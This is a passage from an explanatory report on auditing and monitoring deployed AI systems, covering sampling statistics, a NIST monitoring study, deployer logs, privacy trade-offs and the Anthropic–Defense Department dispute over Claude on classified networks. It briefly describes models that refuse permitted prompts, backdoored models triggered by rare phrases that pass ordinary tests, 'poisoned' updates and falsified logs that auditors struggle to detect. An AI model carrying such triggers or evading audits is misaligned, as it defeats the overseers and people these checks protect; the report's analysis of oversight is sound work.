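Testing a random sample has a similar limit. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 randomly drawn cases in a row, by the same arithmetic as for KPMG's 900 tests. An auditor who finds no failures in 3,000 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so an auditor would need about 30,000 cases without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

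This holds only for the kind of use the auditor sampled. Three thousand ordinary chats provide almost no information about how the model handles a 60-page claim file. If the vendor drew all 3,000 cases from the 60% of use it can see, the upper limit for all use would be 0.6 × 0.1% plus the unseen 40%, or about 40%.

The auditor would do much better to draw the cases from the insurer's own records. If it found no failures, the insurer's failure rate for the period sampled would be below about 0.1%. That might not be good enough, since an insurer that produces 500,000 summaries a year could still have almost 500 bad ones.

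The work would also be slow. The auditor has to compare each summary with the claim file, because the summary alone would not reveal a missing letter. At ten minutes a file, 3,000 files would take 500 hours.

### NIST's study of monitoring

In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study of why organisations find it hard to monitor AI after release. The study combined a review of 87 papers with three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from outside government, and the third had 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although Rao and colleagues give the total as more than 250.

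Attendees described what they monitored, what they would like to monitor and what stopped them. Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme, along with excerpts from the papers. They arrived at six kinds of monitoring:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
- **Operations:** whether the service runs reliably.
- **Human factors:** how people interact with the system, and the quality of what they get from it.
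- **Security:** whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it meets laws and standards.
- **Large-scale impacts:** its wider effects on people.

The vendors' new safeguards are mostly security monitoring. The insurer's problem involves functionality, because the model left out a letter, and human factors, because the clerk trusted the summary. Human factors made up a larger share of the discussion at the workshop than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

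Rao and colleagues found five groups of barriers common to all six kinds. One was a lack of trusted methods, and attendees said it was often unclear what to monitor or how. Another was poor visibility. Speaking about outside applications, one attendee said, "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Employees can also use AI through personal accounts, so an employer with complete records of its official tools may still miss some use.

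The other groups were the speed at which AI products change, weak incentives, and cost. Companies have little reason to report incidents, and some have reason to hide them. Attendees also described a shortage of qualified staff and said that adding human reviewers raises the cost.

The study is a useful record of what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how common each barrier is. Rao and colleagues did not rank the barriers, and they invited people who already worked on the subject. They did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are nearly, but not exactly, word for word. One attendee asked how monitoring differs from an audit, which the study does not answer. A reasonable answer is that monitoring produces a continuous record, while an auditor checks at a given time whether that record is complete and supports the company's claims.

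### Summaries that hide individual conversations

Some vendors publish summaries of how people use their models. Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio. Such tools generally produce a short description of each conversation without personal details, then group similar descriptions. Analysts see the topics and how common they are, but do not read people's messages. A vendor could learn, for example, that 2% of conversations were about insurance claims.

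Protecting privacy makes the analysis less detailed. Suppose the tool hides any group with fewer than 1,000 conversations so that nobody can identify the people in it. If the model gives dangerous advice in 40 conversations about a rare disease, analysts will see them only within a larger group such as "health questions". Lowering the limit to 20 would reveal the problem but make the patients easier to identify. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers, who call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off".

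Clio's developers also acknowledge that the tool cannot tell for certain what a user intended, that its findings may not apply to other AI systems, and that chat data does not reveal all the effects on society. The tool might count the insurer's request as "summarising documents", but it would have no record of the refused claim.

The summaries also leave out traffic that the vendor cannot process for this purpose. They can't include conversations with models on customers' own machines, and they would miss conversations on Bedrock unless Amazon ran a similar tool and shared the results. Under ordinary zero data retention, the text is gone before the vendor can group it with other conversations. Anthropic's new safeguards let software read many conversations together, but customers agreed to this for detecting misuse and might well object to a published summary.

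The 2% figure for insurance claims is therefore hard to interpret. Insurers may seldom use the model, or most of them may use it in ways the vendor can't see. A summary adds detail only about the use the vendor can see.

### Logs kept by the deployer

The most promising remedy is for the deployer to keep its own logs and let an auditor examine them. This could work in all three settings, including open-weight models, because the deployer always has the inputs and outputs at some point. The insurer also has the claim files and knows which claims its clerks refused, so its record would be more complete than any a vendor could assemble.

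The vendors' new safeguards make this more practical, since customers that use them will store conversations in one place. Stripe, a payments company, told Anthropic that it would keep conversation logs in its own Amazon cloud and use its own security controls to govern access and review. But neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's announcement includes a role for outside auditors, and Stripe can decide whether to let one in.

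An auditor would first have to check that the logs were complete, and billing records could help. If the cloud provider billed the insurer for 500,000 requests and the log contains 460,000, the auditor can ask about the missing 40,000. This check would not work for an open-weight model on the insurer's own machines, because nobody bills the insurer for each request.

Even complete logs could be false, and the simulations by Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor who sees only the model's answers would have trouble noticing this.

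Technology may eventually make such tampering harder. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali recommends methods such as remote attestation, in which a computer gives cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. This could let an auditor confirm, without seeing customers' data, that the approved monitoring program was running. Tetali acknowledges unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals by customers who think an alert was wrong.

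A more immediate need is for outside checks on vendors' privacy claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could yet verify that its system finds patterns without staff reading the conversations. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper, but that is the company's own account of its design.

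The period covered by the logs also matters. Thirty days of logs may be enough to catch an attack spread over a week, but a claimant could easily take three months to learn why the insurer refused her claim, and by then the summary would be gone. An auditor concerned with harm to claimants would want the insurer to keep records for at least as long as claimants are allowed to appeal.

### Contract rights to inspect

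A vendor could require customers to keep logs and open them to an independent auditor as a condition of using the model. Anthropic's 30-day rule shows that a vendor with a sought-after product can impose unwelcome terms, but also that this power has limits. Within three months, after working on the design with more than 100 customers, Anthropic had agreed to let eligible customers hold the data themselves.

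Most vendors would have less leverage than Anthropic. An insurer that disliked an inspection clause could move to a competitor or an open-weight model. A vendor also has little reason to insist on the clause, because an audit might show that its model contributed to thousands of wrongly refused claims.

An open-weight vendor could put the same condition in its licence, but to enforce it, the vendor would first have to find out who was running the model. According to attendees at NIST's workshops, many organisations do not monitor for breaches of their terms, even when people retrain models to produce child sexual abuse material. These organisations seem unlikely to enforce a duty to keep logs.

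The right to inspect is more likely to work where the customer's own clients or a regulator want inspections. For example, a hospital that pays an insurer to cover its staff could ask for an annual audit of the insurer's AI summaries. A regulator could require this audit of every insurer, so that no insurer would lose business by agreeing to it. A military customer might refuse inspection on grounds of secrecy.

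Stein and colleagues recommend that governments also collect basic data from AI companies, such as the volume of use in each industry. They point to the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer surveys. Such figures would help to find out how much use the vendor can see, which is the first problem in the bounds calculation, though they would not measure harm.

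### Surveys of users

Surveys can reach people who use a model on their own machines, without anyone inspecting those machines. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI. A similar survey of insurers could cover which models they use and how they run them.

Surveys are much weaker at measuring harm. People at NIST's workshops warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 users have had a serious problem. If half of those 100 answer a survey, but only 5% of the other 9,900 do, the vendor will get 50 answers from people with a problem and 495 from the rest. About 9% of respondents will have had a serious problem, compared with 1% of all users.

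A survey of users can also understate harm. The insurer's clerks are the model's users, and they may be delighted with summaries that save them an hour a day. A missing letter harms the claimants, but the survey would leave them out, and most of them would not know about the model anyway.

The insurer could instead take a random sample of refused claimants, ask them whether its decision overlooked anything, and check their answers against the files. This would cost more than a pop-up survey, but it would find errors that neither the vendor nor the clerks had noticed. Adverse event reporting could add cases from other insurers.

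### Privacy against oversight

Customers have good reasons not to want a vendor to keep their data. Anthropic's customers mentioned privileged legal documents, confidential financial information and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may read. If another company stores such data, the customer may have to notify every client and change contracts. The people described in the documents also benefit when the vendor doesn't keep the data, since a claimant probably does not want her medical history on the servers of an AI company she has never dealt with.

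Vendors have the strongest case for keeping data when they need to detect threats such as a cyberattack that uses many accounts at several companies, because no single customer could see the whole pattern. But this does not justify giving the vendor's staff access to every claim summary, and the new safeguards appear to let vendors look for such attacks without that access. It is unknown whether the safeguards work as well as ordinary retention, because neither company's announcement includes figures on how many attacks the system catches or misses.

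Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), notes that zero data retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. He also points out that OpenAI's system is not a forensic record and that the company has never claimed it was. Many customers will probably welcome having the data but be less happy about having to investigate.

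Privacy is a weaker objection to an audit of the deployer's own logs. The insurer already holds the claimants' medical records, and it could let an auditor read a sample on its premises, under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only the totals. Stored conversations can still leak, and they may reveal a lot about the clerks who wrote them. Rao and colleagues note that sharing logs with personal data without consent may also be illegal.

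How much of this intrusion is worthwhile should depend on the stakes. An insurer that uses a model to draft marketing emails can reasonably delete everything the same day, but one that uses it to help decide claims should keep the summaries and let someone independent compare them with the files.

Monitoring private individuals who run a model at home would require software on their own computers that reports what they type. This would be a severe intrusion, and anybody with bad intentions could remove the software. Vendors of open-weight models have to do most of their checking before release because they cannot monitor the model or take it back afterwards.

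## AI models on classified military networks

Governments can make it a crime to reveal how their armed forces use AI, which goes further than the contracts that businesses can use to hide their AI use from vendors. Much of the public evidence about oversight of AI on classified military networks comes from two American disputes, one inside the startup Clarifai and the other between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

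### Clarifai and Project Maven

Clarifai sells image-recognition software, which websites use to detect nudity, for example. In summer 2017 the Defense Department hired the company for Project Maven, which applied image recognition to drone video, at first in the campaign against Islamic State. Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* reports that about ten Clarifai employees worked on the project. One of them, Amy Liu, said the contract was worth $7 million for six months.

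Accounts differ on what the company told these employees. Matt Zeiler, Clarifai's founder and chief executive, said in NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* that he had briefed everyone he asked to take part. But an employee on the project told NPR that many workers were not entirely clear what their technology was for, and three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler did not at first fully explain the project, even to the people working on it. The employee who spoke to NPR may be one of the three who spoke to Bloomberg. Both versions could be true if Zeiler told employees who the customer was and what the task was, but not what the military would do with the results.

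That missing information matters most for judging harm. The software would mark a lorry in a drone video the same way whether an analyst was counting traffic or choosing a target. EFF, a digital rights group, concluded from public documents about Google's part in Maven that the software would flag people and objects for human review, and that some reviews would lead to missile strikes. Clarifai's engineers could measure how often their software mistook a bus for a lorry, but they could not learn what happened after a mistake.

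Liz O'Sullivan, who ran Clarifai's annotation work, sent Zeiler and the whole staff a letter in January 2019. She asked whether the company would tell employees who its customers were and vet how those customers used the product. About a week later, Zeiler told a staff meeting that the technology would probably end up in weapons, including autonomous ones. O'Sullivan resigned the next day. In *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (ACLU, 2019), she wrote that Maven might only be "counting things", as the Pentagon said, or might be a targeting system for autonomous drones, and that tech workers could not tell which.

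Zeiler argued that better image recognition would save soldiers' lives and reduce civilian casualties. He may be right, but only the military has the records needed to test his claim.

O'Sullivan went on to co-found Arthur, a company that monitors AI systems. She then became chief executive of Parity, which The Markup describes as a platform that automates model risk and algorithmic governance. She later sat on the national advisory committee.

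### How Claude reached classified networks

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the arrangement. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the order on 27 August in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government.

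Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the US Department of Defense used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude also sorted and analysed information in Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to the BBC, as cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

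Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person approving each one.

Only the contract enforced these limits. According to the order, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov included software that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything, even a request to compile files on thousands of Americans.

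The department knew little about how the model worked internally. Before approving each new version, the department and the cloud providers tested it with prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests and learned the results only if the department gave feedback.

### What each side demanded

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

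On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits on use. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

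Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no legal basis. Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next day the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

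### Whether a vendor may set limits

The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty when the vendor of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses.

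As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's executives had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. A unit under attack can't wait for the company to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but an exception that requires the vendor's permission still gives the vendor a say at a critical moment.

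As part of Anthropic's case, Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company knew its models' failures best. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for its staff to read, and a model could legally turn them into a profile of each person overnight.

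The company's argument about reliability seems stronger, because it has technical knowledge that the customer lacks. Its argument about surveillance is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but a weaker reason for a company to impose restrictions that the law doesn't. Still, a vendor can normally decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the customer can buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

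The two positions would also give an auditor different criteria. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans provides a rough one. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the only criterion is the law, and the government may keep its lawyers' interpretation of it secret.

In his memo justifying the designation, Michael also complained that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He was referring to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to one of the department's software suppliers. The record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. A vendor that cannot see how a customer uses its model can find out only by asking. If the customer treats a question as hostile, other vendors will probably ask fewer questions.

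### The court cases and the contract

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic in August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

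The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. It held by two votes to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably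 agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The department had planned to remove Claude by the end of August, but Claude was built into so many systems that this took until early October, according to 정. Parts of the government remained interested in Anthropic. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

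Both cases involve the question of whether Anthropic could have hidden something harmful in the model, and an auditor might have helped answer it. In March Michael told the court that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

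The worry is technically reasonable, because a model trained to misbehave only when it reads a certain rare phrase could pass thousands of ordinary tests. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so the same worry applies to whichever model replaces it. An evaluator with access to the weights and training records would have a better chance of finding a hidden fault than one who could only send prompts, but might still miss some faults.

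### The terms that other vendors accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the department hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's January order applies to every AI services contract, so all three companies have presumably accepted some form of the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth told Anthropic that the other vendors had never raised its concerns and would never have a veto.

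OpenAI's deal apparently also included a "safety layer", which usually means software that screens requests or answers and can block some of them. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called it "safety theater". OpenAI had just reached a deal with a customer that Anthropic was losing, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. Whether he was right depends largely on who controls the software. It would be a stronger limit than anything Anthropic had if OpenAI could update it and the department could not switch it off, but it would add little to a written promise if the department could order a version that never refused.

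A vendor could also ask to place employees with security clearances alongside military users. These employees might see real prompts, which nobody at Anthropic could see. But they could not share what they learned with colleagues who lacked clearance, and their employer would have an interest in keeping its contract.

| Kind of limit | What it can prevent | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
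| **Ban in the contract, as Anthropic had** | Nothing directly | People inside the department and its contractors |
| **"Any lawful use" clause** | Nothing beyond what the law forbids | The department's lawyers and its official overseers |
| **Safety layer** | Requests that the software recognises and blocks | Whoever receives its alerts |
| **Cleared vendor staff** | Nothing directly, though they can object | The staff, who cannot discuss it publicly |

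Tests of the public versions of these models are a poor substitute. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the department was starting to use frontier models tuned for military work. Such models may behave quite differently from the public versions. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov. An outside evaluator who tested only the commercial version could easily overestimate how often a military version would refuse a dangerous request.

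### Why an ordinary audit fails

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarise 200 reports about a building. According to one report, a clinic has moved into the ground floor, but the summary omits this. An officer who has read only the summary approves a strike. An auditor wants to know whether the model contributed to civilian deaths, and how often this happens.

The auditor would probably start with the vendor, which can supply test results and training records but not the prompt or the summary, because those stay on the classified network. If an insurer had run the model on its own computers, the auditor could ask the insurer for the logs. When the customer is the military, the auditor needs a security clearance and the department's agreement that the work requires access, so the department decides who may audit it and when. Anthropic's own clearance took 18 months, while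 METR spent 11 weeks on its first big assessment inside the company.

With the logs, the auditor could find the missing report by comparing the summary with the original 200. To establish what harm followed, the auditor would also need to know what the officer read, what the weapon hit and who was in the building. These records are secret too, and may be wrong. The department might have listed the dead as fighters. People living nearby who know otherwise have no reason to suspect that a language model was involved, and nobody to tell if they did. Adverse event reporting, which might catch a faulty hospital product, would therefore miss this case.

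Defense Department policy requires that autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NPR. Even with complete logs, it would be hard to define what level is appropriate. If the logs showed that an officer approved 120 targets in an hour, a person would formally have made every decision, but an auditor would still have to find out what the officer could check in 30 seconds per target.

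Counting breaches of a surveillance ban is no easier. Suppose a network handles two million prompts in a year, and an auditor checks 3,000 at random and finds no breach. The true rate is then probably below 0.1%, but that could still mean up to 2,000 breaches. One of those prompts might have searched the records of 100,000 people, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of how many people the military watched. If the software records risk scores, as Claude Gov's did, the auditor would do better to check the highest-scoring prompts first and then sample the rest.

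Finally, the auditor would need permission to publish. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, METR could say so and describe some of what was missing. An auditor of a classified system could go to prison for revealing secret findings. The department could declassify a favourable conclusion and keep an unfavourable one secret, and readers could not tell how many reports had been withheld.

### Who could check instead

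Some people can already see classified records, or could get permission to. They differ mainly in how much they depend on the department:

| | What they can see | Independence from the department | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Department testers** | The model, and potentially logs and outcomes | Low | Their superiors |
| **Inspector general** | Most records, unless the secretary blocks an audit | Moderate | The secretary and Congress, and sometimes the public |
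| **Congressional committees** | What they ask for and manage to obtain | High | Members and cleared staff, and sometimes the public |
| **Cleared outside evaluators** | Whatever the department agrees to show | Depends on who hires them | Whoever their contract names |

The department's own testers are the obvious first choice to assess these models, because they already examine each one before it goes into use. They could also compare a model's outputs with what later turned out to be true, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. The military has a strong reason to find models that give its officers bad information, but less reason to look for illegal surveillance or civilian deaths that nobody has reported.

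The Anthropic dispute also shows how easily a department can bypass its own checks. The department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before Hegseth could designate a supplier. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. He said his office had taken over such work in a reorganisation, but Lin found that this broke the rules. A similar conflict of interest could arise if the officials who bought a model also judged whether it was safe.

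**The inspector general** is a watchdog inside the Defense Department whose auditors can examine classified programmes and demand documents. The office is probably the best existing route to the logs. An inspector could, for example, pick 200 strikes at random, find out which ones involved a model, and compare its summaries with the intelligence behind them. But the law lets the secretary stop an audit that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. The president can also remove an inspector general, as Trump did in this department in January 2025. The office would also need staff who understand language models, and they are in short supply everywhere.

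Congressional committees are more independent, since their members do not work for the secretary. They can hold closed hearings, control the department's budget and ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate. But they have few technical staff and depend heavily on the department for information.

The law behind the first designation required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent committees six identical letters that contained no such discussion. The committees did not ask for the missing explanation, even though the law entitled them to it and the case was widely reported, so they seem unlikely to check whether a secret summary omits a clinic.

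Outside evaluators with security clearances could supply the missing expertise. They might come from a research organisation that already does classified work, or from a group such as METR if some of its staff obtained clearances. The vendor could let them examine the model's internals, and the department could give them the logs and the records of what happened afterwards. They would then have access to both kinds of evidence, while neither Anthropic nor the department had access to both.

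An evaluator that depends on the department for contracts would have much the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by a vendor. It would be safer for Congress or the inspector general to choose and pay the evaluator, and for the law to guarantee the evaluator access. The full report could go to the congressional committees, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a regulator the complete audit of a company.

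The public could get a shorter report that did not reveal any operations. It might state how many uses the evaluators sampled, how many broke the law or the contract, how many errors may have contributed to civilian deaths, and whether the department had withheld anything. The department would object that even totals can help an enemy, and it would sometimes be right. It could delay the figures by a year or combine them across several programmes, but the evaluators should be free to say that it had done so.
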